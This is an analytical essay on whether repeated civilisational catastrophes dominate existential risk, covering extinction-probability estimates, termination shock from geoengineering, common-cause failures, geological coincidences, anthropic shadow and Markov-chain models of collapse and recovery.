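The hardest quantity to estimate is the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, and one of their own cases shows that it may be tiny. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a flaw that had gone unnoticed through five years of operation. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but people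 could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original limit.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding arguments that don't share the weaknesses of the first. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this in a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge as a dangerous one must, and that if both arguments failed, the survival of old, dense stars would still rule out a black hole that could quickly consume the Earth. The danger would be real only if all three arguments failed. Even so, a very low estimate of risk can be overconfident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities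 below 10⁻⁴⁰, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a chain of reasoning.

### Grilo's reply

Grilo puts the risk of extinction through nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year. In a 2024 comment on Ord's forum post "The Precipice Revisited", Stephen Clare told Grilo that giving almost any weight to models with higher estimates would greatly raise this figure.

Grilo said he used to find this kind of argument persuasive, but that it often leaves out how the weight we give a model should depend on what the model predicts. In his view, a high risk of extinction conflicts with the low starting estimate based on past wars. He added that he knew of no detailed quantitative model that predicted a high risk.

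He is right that nobody has to give every model equal weight, and that Bayes' rule takes weight away from a model that made bad predictions. But suppose a model puts the yearly risk of extinction through war at one in 10,000. Under that model, humanity had a 94 per cent chance of surviving the 600 years covered by Grilo's data on wars, so our survival is barely evidence against it. For the model to add less than 6 × 10⁻¹² to the mean, its weight would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Survival alone can't reduce the weight that far, especially as nobody would be here to record extinction.

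Grilo's stronger evidence is the size of past wars. He fitted 111 models to the historical death tolls and combined them into a yearly extinction risk of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. A forum user called Linch doubted that so few data points could rule out other distributions. Many curves fit the recorded wars about equally well but give very different probabilities for a war far larger than any on record. One of Grilo's own checks partly supports this. Using a power law, a type of curve with a very heavy tail, he got a yearly risk of 1.72 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the 33 deadliest years, and the risk rose above 10⁻⁹ when he included more of the milder ones. He replied that power laws exaggerate the danger, because they make going from 80 million deaths to 8 billion as likely as going from 8 billion to 800 billion, which is more people than exist.

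The two also argued about height. Grilo said that nobody needs a record of billions of years to know that a person won't grow as tall as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Linch agreed, but said that our confidence comes from several separate facts about bones, food, air and the speed of growth, and hardly at all from a curve fitted to measured heights. Ord and colleagues ask for independent arguments of this kind. A curve alone is less trustworthy. Another commenter pointed out that several people born since 1980 have been taller than 242 centimetres, although a normal distribution with an average male height of 172 centimetres and a standard deviation of 8 gives a man only about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of reaching that height. Grilo answered, fairly, that he had fitted his curves to the largest wars, and that the same method applied to the tallest people would not have ruled out 242 centimetres.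 But nobody in the thread offered physical limits on human extinction through war comparable to those on height.

Grilo had also made an explicit allowance for what he might have missed. One of the two estimates behind his figure for nuclear war multiplies three numbers:

- a 1.31 per cent yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war;
- a 4.22 per cent chance that this leaves the world with too little food;
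- a one in a million chance that the shortage kills everyone.

The product is 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. He said the last number was meant to cover unknown unknowns, and that his estimate would otherwise have been orders of magnitude lower.

The meaning of the one in a million figure doesn't affect the probability of a single extinction, but it greatly affects the probability of two. If each famine has an independent one in a million chance of killing everyone, a successor species with the same weapons would face the same yearly risk of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the figure is instead our credence that every such famine would kill everyone, a first extinction of this kind would show that this is true. The successor's yearly risk would then be 1.31 per cent of 4.22 per cent, or about one in 1,800, which is about 5 per cent over a century. An allowance for unknown unknowns seems closer to the second meaning, since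 the worry is presumably that we have misunderstood how famines work.

In a separate discussion, Grilo agreed that it would be far too confident to put the risk of nuclear extinction at 10⁻²⁰. Squaring 5.93 × 10⁻¹² gives an even lower number, about 3.5 × 10⁻²³. Two extinctions should be less likely than one, but a forecaster who distrusts such small numbers for one extinction has reason to distrust them for two if the same mistake could have affected both estimates.

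### The hundredth civilisation

Arepo ran into a related problem while designing his models of repeated collapse. If humanity reached its hundredth civilisation, having neither died out nor settled other star systems, people would have strong evidence that both outcomes were very unlikely for any one civilisation. He wasn't sure whether the models should use those revised odds for the hundredth civilisation. He later decided they shouldn't, because users mostly want to compare the effects of actions they might take now, and have to do so with the information they have now.

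Whether he is right depends on the question. Let c be the probability that a time of perils ends in a recoverable collapse, and suppose that survivors always rebuild. A forecaster thinks c is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, so its mean is 0.7. To reach the hundredth civilisation, humanity has to go through 99 recoverable collapses. The probability of this is the mean of 0.5⁹⁹ and 0.9⁹⁹, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and almost all of it comes from the case where c is 0.9. Raising 0.7 to the 99th power instead gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is too low by a factor of some thirty billion.

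The forecaster can get the correct answer in two ways. One is to assume each value of c in turn, keep it fixed through all 99 collapses, and average the two results. The forecaster doesn't revise c in this method because its value is assumed. The other is to use a single sequence and revise the odds of the two values after each collapse. The probability of the first collapse is then 0.70, that of the second given the first is 0.76, that of the third given the first two is 0.81, and so on towards 0.9. It is a mistake to average the values of c first and then hold the average fixed. Users of a calculator make this mistake if they enter their best guess for each step and treat the result as a forecast.

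Uncertainty about the risk also makes long periods without a catastrophe more likely. David Johnston, in *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, starts with a deliberately high 5 per cent chance of nuclear war in the first year. If the chance stays at 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is only 0.6 per cent. If the estimate instead falls after each year of peace, the chance of avoiding war is 17 per cent. With more realistic inputs, the same change lowers the chance of war within the century from 76 per cent to 57 per cent. So a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should expect more centuries with no catastrophe, and more with several, than a fixed rate implies.

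Arepo, however, mainly wanted to know how much a recoverable collapse would reduce humanity's chance of reaching the stars, and for that purpose it is a mistake to treat the collapse as evidence. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and that in both of them a rebuilt civilisation has the same prospects as the one before it. In the first world, a time of perils has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a recoverable collapse, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of eventually reaching the stars. In the second, those figures are 90 per cent and 20 per cent. Before any collapse, a forecaster who doesn't know which world is real gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of success. After seeing a collapse, the forecaster should think the second world nine times as likely as the first, and the estimate falls to 26 per cent. That drop of 24 percentage points reflects only what the forecaster has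 learned about which world is real. The collapse does no long-run harm in either world, so a funder who paid to prevent it because of the drop would not improve humanity's chances.

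## Does a first catastrophe make a second more or less likely?

A collapse could do lasting harm by making another catastrophe more likely. Premise 3 of the argument for ignoring double catastrophes excludes that possibility, and how safe the premise is depends a good deal on the time between the two disasters.

Suppose a pandemic destroys the world's industry, and three years later a volcanic eruption ruins the harvests. The survivors have no fertiliser factories, little stored food and nobody to import more from, so an eruption that today's world would survive could kill most of them. The pandemic makes the eruption much more likely to be a catastrophe, though no more likely to happen. If the same eruption came ten thousand years later, after people had rebuilt, the pandemic would make almost no difference. The assumption that the two catastrophes are independent is therefore easier to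 defend when the second comes after recovery, and easiest when it strikes a species that evolved a hundred million years after humans died out.

Even so, a rebuilt human civilisation would share much with ours. Its people would presumably be about as aggressive and careless as we are, and they could obtain the same weapons. Shared features like these affect the size of the successor's risk, but the two catastrophes are still independent for a forecaster who knows how dangerous those features are.

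The first civilisation can also leave behind things that change the risk for the next. The plutonium used in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three quarters of it would remain after 10,000 years. People who found a store of it could skip one of the hardest steps in building a bomb. Exhausted mines and oil fields can also change the risk.

A first catastrophe could be linked to a second in four main ways. It could trigger the second directly, or one cause could produce both. Survivors could also be more vulnerable, or more careful, than people were before.

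### A collapse that stops the cooling

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight. It might cost only several billion dollars a year, but the particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario based on this weakness.

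In the scenario, greenhouse gases warm the planet until governments start spraying particles to cool it, perhaps because scientists warn that a major ice sheet is about to collapse. Temperatures stabilise, but emissions continue, so the particles offset more and more warming, and everyone has a strong reason to keep spraying. Then a pandemic or a nuclear war destroys the world's ability to do so. As the last particles fall out, the temperature rises by around 2 °C per decade, about ten times the current rate, towards the level it would have reached without any spraying.

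The people facing this warming have just lived through a collapse. Baum and colleagues imagine them in isolated farming regions, with no trade between regions and with fuel and fertiliser running out. They might survive that alone, since humans have fed themselves without machines for most of their history. Rising heat makes it harder, because a few very hot days while a crop is flowering or setting seed can ruin the harvest. Communities could store food in good years to get through bad ones, but the speed of the change may be a worse problem. A different crop might suit a region every few years, and farmers might not know which one to plant or have the seed for it. The climate scientists who could advise them would probably be gone. In an extreme case, no existing crop would grow in a given season.

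Baum and colleagues are uncertain how this would end. Survivors might adapt and use what they had learned to build a stronger civilisation, they might never recover, or humanity might die out. If the first disaster were a nuclear war, soot from burning cities would cool the planet at first, and rapid warming would follow once both the soot and the particles had left the atmosphere.

A collapse would cause sudden warming of this kind only if the world were relying on geoengineering. In that case, a collapse large enough to stop the spraying would make the warming almost certain, and otherwise it would be unlikely. If the chance of such a collapse is 1 per cent while the world depends on the particles, the chance of both disasters is also close to 1 per cent. Treating the disasters as independent, with a 1 per cent chance of each, would put the chance of both at 0.01 per cent.

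Baum and colleagues used the scenario to derive a rule for deciding whether to spray at all. They assumed that the overriding aim is to avoid the permanent destruction of advanced civilisation, that successful cooling carries almost no risk of this, and that people would rarely stop spraying unless a collapse forced them to. The amount by which spraying reduces the probability of permanent destruction is then approximately

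P(R) × P(PD | R) − P(D\*) × P(PD | D)

PD stands for permanent destruction, R for ordinary climate change with no spraying and no other catastrophe, and D for the double catastrophe. D\* covers the collapses that would lead to permanent destruction only if the cooling also stopped. If the first product is one in 1,000 and the second is one in 500, spraying does more harm than good by this standard, even though most futures would be better with it. Baum and colleagues expect that people suffering from severe warming might spray anyway, so they suggest that it could be wiser not to develop the technology, which would keep the option out of reach.

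The rule assumes that spraying doesn't change the probability of the first collapse, though the paper acknowledges that it might. Milder temperatures could make societies better able to withstand wars and pandemics. But a country that benefits from warming, as Russia might, could object to the spraying, and the dispute could lead to war. Geoengineering would then make the first catastrophe more likely as well as the second.

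### Could people keep the cooling going?

Climate researchers call the sudden warming that could follow the end of solar geoengineering a termination shock. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) thought that earlier writers had mostly studied how bad it would be and had neglected how likely it was. They argue that a shock can happen only if the cooling is large, stops suddenly and stays off for many months. Cooling of a few tenths of a degree could stop overnight without a shock. A larger amount could end safely if people phased it out over around 50 years for each degree.

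If spraying stopped and anyone resumed it within a few months, temperatures would hardly change. About 92 per cent of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a month, and more than half would remain after eight months. The land and oceans also take time to warm. A terrorist attack on the aircraft would therefore achieve little if several countries kept spare ones, and a government that wanted to end the cooling would have to stop every other country from continuing it.

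Parker and Irvine also worked out how poor the world would have to become before it couldn't afford the spraying. They assumed a first-year cost of $50 billion, the top of the range of estimates. Global output would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before this exceeded 1 per cent of the combined output of the 20 largest economies. China or the United States could pay for it alone, within the same 1 per cent limit, after losing 70 per cent of its output. By comparison, European output fell by 13 per cent through the First World War and the 1918 influenza together, and by 21 per cent through the Second World War.

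This is a good argument that a local or regional disaster would not cause a termination shock. It is much weaker if industrial civilisation collapses worldwide. Parker and Irvine accept that an asteroid strike, a global nuclear war or a catastrophic pandemic could end the spraying everywhere, and that few policies could then prevent the shock. A budget calculation also works only if aircraft, fuel and sulphur are still for sale, and they would not be for survivors farming by hand. The precautions make the second disaster less likely overall, but if the first disaster is a global collapse, the second still almost certainly follows.

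They reply that geoengineering is not unique in this respect, because people also depend on modern farming and healthcare, and losing those would add to the suffering after any global calamity. That is true, but it counts against independence, because it means a collapse could trigger further disasters even without geoengineering. The size of the second disaster is easier to control than its probability after a collapse. Baum and colleagues recommend cutting emissions and, if people do spray particles to cool the planet, using fewer of them, since both would reduce the warming that returns when spraying stops.

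### One cause for two disasters

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and left all but one of its emergency diesel generators useless. The plant had several so that one could run if another broke down. They failed together because the same tsunami hit the whole plant, not because one generator's failure caused another's.

Reliability engineers often allow for such cases with the beta-factor model. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a probability p of failing when needed. A share β of each pump's failures comes from causes that strike both pumps, and the rest affect that pump alone. The probability that both fail is

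P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

When β is small, this is close to βp + p². The first term covers shared causes, and the second is the probability if the failures were independent. If p is one in 10,000 and β is 5 per cent, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is 10⁻⁸, so engineers who only squared p would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 500. The shared-cause term is larger whenever β exceeds p.

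A third pump would barely help if the shared causes would disable it too. The probability of three separate failures would be only about 10⁻¹², but the probability of a shared failure would still be 5 × 10⁻⁶. It would be better to reduce β, for example by putting the pumps in different buildings or buying them from different manufacturers.

A war between great powers could be a shared cause of this kind, because it could lead to both nuclear strikes and the release of an engineered virus. Suppose each disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in some period, and 5 per cent of that chance comes from wars that would cause both. The figures are then the same as for the pumps. If p is instead 10⁻¹⁰, which is closer to Grilo's estimates, the same β gives a joint probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². That is 500 million times p², though still too small for most people to worry about.

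Engineers can estimate β by counting how pumps and generators have failed in many plants. Too few civilisations have collapsed to do the same for them, so the 5 per cent here is only an illustration. The model also describes an event that hits both units, so it is better suited to disasters that happen close together. A war can't directly strike two civilisations ten thousand years apart, so for them β in this strict sense is close to zero. A link would have to come from something that lasts, such as the leftover plutonium or a change in how people behave.

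### Do impacts and giant eruptions coincide?

The Earth has a long record of two kinds of natural disaster. Asteroids and comets hit it and leave craters. Molten rock also sometimes pours out over huge areas, much more slowly, and forms what geologists call a flood basalt province. Several mass extinctions happened at about the same time as an impact, a flood basalt eruption or both. Geologists disagree about whether impacts and flood basalts coincide by chance or are causally connected.

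In *Contemporaneous mass extinctions, continental flood basalts, and 'impact signals'*, Phipps Morgan and colleagues (2004) calculated a one in eight chance that at least one large impact in the past 400 million years would coincide with both a flood basalt and a mass extinction. They counted evidence for four. If coincidences happen at random at the rate their figure implies, the chance of four or more is about one in 84,000. They concluded that the events must be causally linked, and proposed that hot rock rising through the Earth's mantle might cause both the lava and huge gas explosions that leave traces resembling those of an impact. If so, the apparent pairs of disasters would have had a single cause.

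White and Saunders (2005), in *Volcanism, impact and mass extinctions*, by contrast, saw no need for impacts to cause eruptions. After re-estimating how often each happens, they found that three coincidences between the two in the past 300 million years would be likely by chance alone, with more than three becoming increasingly unlikely. They noted that both happen much more often than mass extinctions, and suggested that the very largest extinctions may need both at once.

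Part of the difficulty is that an eruption of this kind has no exact date. White, quoted in Innovations Report's *Volcanoes, asteroids and mass extinctions*, said that a whole province probably takes 1 to 5 million years to form, with quiet periods of hundreds or thousands of years between eruptions. The expected number of coincidences depends heavily on this duration. Suppose 19 provinces and ten giant impacts are scattered at random over 300 million years. If each province takes one million years to form, we should expect about 0.6 impacts to happen while a province is forming. If each takes five million, we should expect about 3.2. These estimates also leave out craters that nobody has found or dated, and most impacts hit the ocean.

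The counts of 19 and ten come from *Correlating 300 million years of catastrophes* (Ivanov, 2024), which tested the question with a computer simulation. Ivanov warned that geologists who look only for matches can easily find them. When he generated two lists of 30 random ages, with uncertainties like those of real rocks, ten pairs matched. So he compared the overlap between the real ages of craters and provinces with the overlap between random ages that had the same uncertainties. Giant impacts, which he defined as those with craters wider than 40 kilometres, overlapped with continental flood basalts slightly more than in the average simulation. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, and he put the probability of getting it by chance at 0.41. By the same method, the overlap with mass extinctions was 7.5 standard deviations above the simulated average for giant impacts and 5.3 above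 it for continental flood basalts.

Ivanov concluded that impacts and eruptions were independent. His result fits independence, but he could not have detected a weak link with only ten craters of uncertain age. He also found a possible link between giant impacts and peaks in atmospheric carbon dioxide, at 2.92 standard deviations, just below the three he required for a reliable match. If the probability p of one catastrophe is very small, even a correlation far too weak for this test to detect would make p² a badly wrong estimate of the probability of two. The test is better evidence against a common cause that produces most impacts and eruptions together.

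Ivanov also found that extinctions were worse when more of the possible causes coincided. The extinctions of about 66 and 252 million years ago were the most severe, and each coincided with a giant impact, a flood basalt and a carbon dioxide peak. Two others, in which more than 40 per cent of genera disappeared, coincided with a flood basalt and a carbon dioxide peak. Those that eliminated 20 per cent or fewer coincided with at most one of the three. This pattern rests on only nine extinctions, and the impact 252 million years ago is doubtful. The crater that Ivanov matched to it has three published ages, and sediments from that time lack the platinum-group metals that an impact should have left.

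A single large disaster often seems to have been enough for a lesser extinction. *Comparison of the ages of large-body impacts, flood-basalt eruptions, ocean-anoxic events* (Rampino and Caldeira, 2018) found that at least 10 of the 11 documented extinctions in the past 260 million years coincided with either a very large crater or a continental flood basalt. This is consistent with Ivanov's view that combinations of disasters make extinctions more severe.

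The geological evidence mainly supports treating natural disasters as roughly independent when assessing risks to human civilisation. It is less useful for estimating how often two would strike the same generation of survivors, because events that appear to coincide in the geological record can be hundreds of thousands of years apart. It also doesn't cover wars or engineered viruses, which are linked through human decisions.

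### Vulnerable survivors and careful survivors

A disaster can both weaken people and teach them something. After the First World War, governments founded the League of Nations to prevent another. But the war also left Germany with grievances that Hitler later exploited, and a second world war began 21 years after the first ended. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line because the Cuban missile crisis of the previous year had frightened them. The crisis was only a near miss, and both governments still had the means to act on what they had learned.

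Archaeologists have looked for the net effect in much older populations. Riris, Silva and colleagues studied population changes over 30,000 years in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024). Archaeologists commonly estimate such changes indirectly, from the number of dated remains from each period. The data came from 16 locations around the world (*Historical data suggest hard knocks to human societies build long-term resilience*, a 2024 news summary). The disturbances included volcanic eruptions, drying climates, warfare and colonialism (Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations*, 2024).

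Riris and colleagues compared populations with each other and over time. They found that populations with frequent downturns became better at resisting later ones and recovering from them. Farming and herding societies suffered downturns more easily than others but were more resilient overall.

If that pattern held for civilisations, a first collapse would make a second less likely, or at least less severe. But the pattern might instead arise because fragile populations disappeared early, leaving only those that had been tough from the start. Following populations through time should help address this, because researchers can compare a population's later downturns with its own earlier ones.

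The result is harder to apply to a worldwide collapse. A region that lost much of its population could still trade with its neighbours, learn from them or receive migrants, but a global collapse would leave every region in trouble at once. Prehistoric people also had no industry to lose. A farmer who survived a drought still knew how to farm, but few people today could make fertiliser or antibiotics without supplies from many other places. Prehistoric populations also benefited from the frequency of disturbances. People who face a drought every generation have reason to keep stores and remember how to use them, whereas most people would have no such habits if a single collapse came after centuries of growth. It is even less certain that their descendants would remember its lessons ten thousand years later.

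Regional prehistory gives some reason to expect survivors to adapt, and to doubt that every disaster leaves people weaker. But we can't infer from it whether adaptation or weakening would be the larger effect after the loss of industrial civilisation. Baum and colleagues think that rural communities far from the initial disaster would be among the best placed to survive, because they already know how to feed themselves. They recommend supporting such communities in advance, which would reduce the chance that a second disaster kills all the survivors of the first.

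When p is very small, greater vulnerability can matter far more than greater care. If p is one in a million, greater care can at best lower the probability of both catastrophes from one in a trillion to zero, while greater vulnerability could raise it to as much as one in a million. Even a small chance of vulnerability can then outweigh a large chance of care. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that survivors learn enough to avoid any second catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance that they are weak enough to have a 10 per cent risk of one. On average q is then one in a thousand, which is a thousand times p.

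Greater care can matter more when p is larger. If each civilisation would normally have a 30 per cent chance of collapse, the chance of two collapses is 9 per cent. Halving the successor's risk lowers this to 4.5 per cent.

### Combinations that leave no observers

Any record of past disasters comes from a world where someone survived to study it, which leaves a gap in the evidence that researchers call the anthropic shadow. A simple model with two kinds of disaster, such as large impacts and large eruptions, can show how the shadow affects evidence about whether disasters are linked.

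Suppose each long era of a planet's history has a 10 per cent chance of an impact and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of an eruption. Suppose also that either disaster would prevent a technological civilisation from arising in the next era. Then no civilisation will find an impact or an eruption in the era just before its own, however common they are. Scientists will therefore underestimate both risks. But they won't see a false link between the two, because excluding the planets that had an impact doesn't change the share of the remaining planets that had an eruption.

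The result is different if a civilisation can still arise after either disaster alone but not after both in the same era. Out of 100 planets, we should expect:

| | Eruption | No eruption |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | 1 planet | 9 planets |
| **No impact** | 9 planets | 81 planets |

Civilisations can arise on 99 of these planets, and none will find that both disasters struck its planet in the previous era. An impact will seem to their scientists to protect a planet from eruptions, although the true chance of an eruption in an era with an impact is 10 per cent. Now suppose the disasters are strongly linked, so that half of all impacts come with an eruption. Five planets then have both disasters, but the civilisations on the other 95 still find no combinations, so this absence cannot help them distinguish a q of 10 per cent from a q of 50 per cent.

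Our ancestors survived whatever happened 66 and 252 million years ago, so Ivanov could include those combinations in his data. If a worse combination had killed them, nobody would have been here to date the craters. Few cases are missing if fatal combinations are rare, but their absence from the Earth's record can't establish that they are rare.

This problem affects regional archaeology less, because archaeologists need not descend from the people they study. They can dig up a settlement that a drought weakened and a war then emptied for good. If two disasters had done the same to all of humanity, nobody would be left to find the remains.

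## When do repeated catastrophes dominate total risk?

Even without records of collapsed civilisations, we can calculate how likely a second catastrophe must be for repeated catastrophes to make up most of the risk of losing the future. The algebra below is not from Arepo or Grilo, and its inputs are only illustrative.

### If every civilisation has the same odds

Suppose a time of perils ends in direct extinction with probability d, recoverable collapse with probability c, or existential security with probability s, where d + c + s = 1. Suppose also that the survivors of a collapse always rebuild, and that every new civilisation faces the same d, c and s.

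Let F be the probability that humanity ultimately fails. Humanity can fail by dying out in the present time of perils, which has probability d. It can also collapse first, with probability c, and fail later. A rebuilt civilisation is in exactly our position, so its probability of failure is F as well:

F = d + cF

Taking cF from both sides and dividing by 1 − c gives

F = d / (1 − c)

The term cF is the part of the total risk that involves at least one collapse. Its share of the total is cF/F = c. In this model, then, repeated catastrophes make up most of the risk only if c is above one half, that is, if a time of perils is more likely than not to end in a recoverable collapse.

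Two cases show the difference:

| | d = 0.05, c = 0.15 | d = 0.05, c = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no collapse first | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction after exactly one collapse | 0.75% | 3% |
| Extinction after two or more collapses | 0.13% | 4.5% |
| Ultimate failure, F | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Share of F that involves a collapse | 15% | 60% |

In the second case, humanity collapses one and a half times on average before its fate is settled, and direct extinction accounts for less than half of the total risk.

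The collapses are only indirectly responsible for the higher total. Since 1 − c equals d + s, the formula can be written as F = d/(d + s), which does not contain c. Suppose a player rolls a die, loses on a one, wins on a two and rolls again on anything else. The player loses half the time. Two thirds of the losses come after at least one extra roll, but the extra rolls don't make losing more likely, because each one leaves the player with the same even chance as before.

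F is higher in the second case because s has fallen from 0.80 to 0.35 while d has stayed the same. If the extra collapses had instead replaced extinction and security in equal proportion, d would be about 0.024, s would be about 0.376, and F would still be 5.9 per cent. Collapses would come before 60 per cent of failures without making failure more likely.

In this model, a collapse therefore doesn't change civilisation's long-run prospects, however many people it kills, because the probability of ultimate failure is F both before and after it. A funder who prevented one collapse would leave civilisation in its time of perils, with the same probability of failure. Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, came close to this view when he called a recoverable breakdown of global civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Anyone who thinks such a breakdown matters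 more than that for the long run has to believe that it changes the probability of ultimate failure.

### If a collapse changes the odds

Let F1 be the probability of ultimate failure after one recoverable collapse. It covers survivors who never rebuild, rebuilt civilisations that die out, and any number of further collapses. The equation becomes

F = d + c × F1

and most of the risk passes through a collapse when

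c × F1 > d

Suppose d is one in a million, c is 1 per cent and F1 is 10 per cent. The indirect path then has a probability of c × F1, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times that of direct extinction. Squaring d would underestimate this probability at one in a trillion, because c and F1 can both be much larger than d.

Dividing the condition by c gives F1 > d/c. In this example d/c is one in ten thousand, so collapses dominate the total risk unless humanity would still have a better than 99.99 per cent chance of success after one. With d at 0.05 and c at 0.15, F1 would have to be above one third. Since F1 can't be higher than 1, collapses can never dominate if they are less likely than direct extinction. The argument for worrying about repeated collapse is therefore strongest if direct extinction is extremely unlikely, as Grilo thinks, and recoverable collapse is not.

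The condition identifies the path that most failures take, but not how much harm each collapse does. A collapse lowers humanity's chance of success from 1 − F to 1 − F1, whereas extinction would reduce it to zero. As a fraction of the harm done by extinction, a collapse therefore costs

(F1 − F) / (1 − F)

When every civilisation has the same odds, a collapse does no long-run harm, even if c is 0.60. In the example with F1 at 10 per cent, a collapse does about a tenth of the long-run harm of an extinction but is ten thousand times as likely, so the expected loss from collapse is about a thousand times as large.

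F1 can be split into two parts. Let R be the probability that survivors regain roughly today's technology, and G the probability that humanity ultimately fails even so. Then

F1 = (1 − R) + R × G

If R is 95 per cent and G is 5 per cent, F1 is 9.75 per cent. Researchers have written far more about R than about G.

### Would survivors recover?

Luisa Rodriguez attempted an unusually detailed estimate of R in a draft that she wrote in 2019 and 2020. She imagined survivors who had lost farming as well as industry, and asked whether their descendants would regain technological civilisation before a natural disaster killed them all. (Rodriguez dealt in a companion post with the separate question of whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction.)

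Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expected it to return within years if the climate allowed. An industrial revolution has happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song China came close to one, while others think that eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. With only one case as evidence, Rodriguez took 10,000 years as her best guess for the average time from farming to industry, and 90,000 years as a pessimistic one. She then assumed that leftover goods, books and institutions would make this transition 3 to 90 times faster.

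If rebuilding takes T years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any year, and if humans face a constant yearly risk λ of natural extinction, the chance that they rebuild first is

R = 1 / (1 + λT)

Rodriguez took λ to be 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. At the quick end of her published range, 10,000 years divided by 90 is about 110 years, which makes R 99.99 per cent. At the slow end, 90,000 years divided by 3 is 30,000 years, which makes R 97 per cent. She also tried 1 in 14,000, an upper limit on the natural risk that other researchers had derived from the survival of *Homo sapiens* alone. This lowers R in the slow case to 32 per cent, which is a worst case because the true risk is very probably far below that limit.

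Her speed-up factor depends heavily on books. People largely lost the ability to make concrete structures between Roman times and 1824, even though they could examine the Colosseum. Rodriguez answered that the Romans' successors had no instructions, whereas today's world has some 2.6 million libraries. About 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts.

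When she published the draft, she added a note saying that she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme global warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She gave no new figure, but under the formula, R would be 74 per cent if the average time to rebuild were 300,000 years.

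Other writers' estimates are rougher. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in Arepo's *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025), put the chance of recovery at 95 per cent or more with present natural resources, and at below 90 per cent if people had already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans would survive but could never rebuild from.

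These probabilities are all high, but not high enough to make collapse unimportant when direct extinction is very unlikely. In the earlier example, d is one in a million and c is 1 per cent. If R is 99.99 per cent, Rodriguez's most optimistic figure, failed recovery contributes 1 per cent of one in ten thousand, or one in a million, which equals the risk of direct extinction. If R is 95 per cent, it contributes 500 times as much. Neither figure includes risks that arise after recovery.

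### States and transitions

Arepo reads recovery in Rodriguez's sense as a return to roughly the level of early nineteenth-century England. A society at that level still has to reach today's technology and then survive its own time of perils. Arepo suspects that writers on collapse treat recovery as the hard part because they assume humanity can repeat whatever it has done before. He calls this recklessly optimistic, and designed his models to follow a civilisation until it becomes interstellar.

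The models are Markov chains. A Markov chain is a set of states, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The next move depends only on the present state and not on how the civilisation got there. In the simplest version, which Arepo called cyclical, civilisation could move up and down between levels of technology any number of times, with the same odds on every visit. Arepo (2023), in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, revised it to have seven states:

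- extinction;
- preindustrial, with technology from before the first industrial revolution;
- industrial, with technology comparable to that revolution but no means of destroying civilisation;
- the current time of perils, which began with nuclear weapons in 1945;
- a future time of perils, when a world that has suffered a serious setback again has such weapons;
- multiplanetary, with at least two isolated settlements that could each survive without the other;
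- interstellar, and so existentially secure.

Once civilisation has died out or settled other planets, it stays in that state. From a time of perils, it can fall to an industrial or preindustrial state, die out, or settle other planets. A preindustrial society can industrialise or die out, and an industrial one can enter a new time of perils or die out.

Arepo began with a single state for all times of perils. He split it because a successor would differ from us in fairly predictable ways. It would have to get through its own equivalents of the Cuban missile crisis to reach where we are now. It would have almost none of the fossil fuels we used to build our civilisation, but it would have the remains of our technology and at least one disaster to learn from. He also removed an earlier state in which survivors of a disaster struggle to stay alive, because Rodriguez had concluded that people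 would almost certainly get through it.

Solving the chain means writing an equation like F = d + cF for every state. For example, the chance of success from a preindustrial state is the chance of industrialising times the chance of success from an industrial state.

Arepo published one set of results from the simple calculator as an illustration and warned against taking them too seriously. In these results, humanity had a 0.52 chance of becoming interstellar from the current time of perils, 0.23 from a preindustrial state, 0.27 from an industrial one and 0.28 from a future time of perils. A fall to preindustrial technology therefore lowered the chance by 0.29, which is 56% of the 0.52 reduction that extinction would cause.

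Most of that loss would remain even if survivors were certain to recover. Survivors who have already returned to a new time of perils have only a 0.28 chance, which is 0.24 below ours. The other 0.05 comes from the difficulty of getting from a preindustrial state to that point. On these inputs, somebody who studied only the probability of recovery would miss more than four fifths of the loss.

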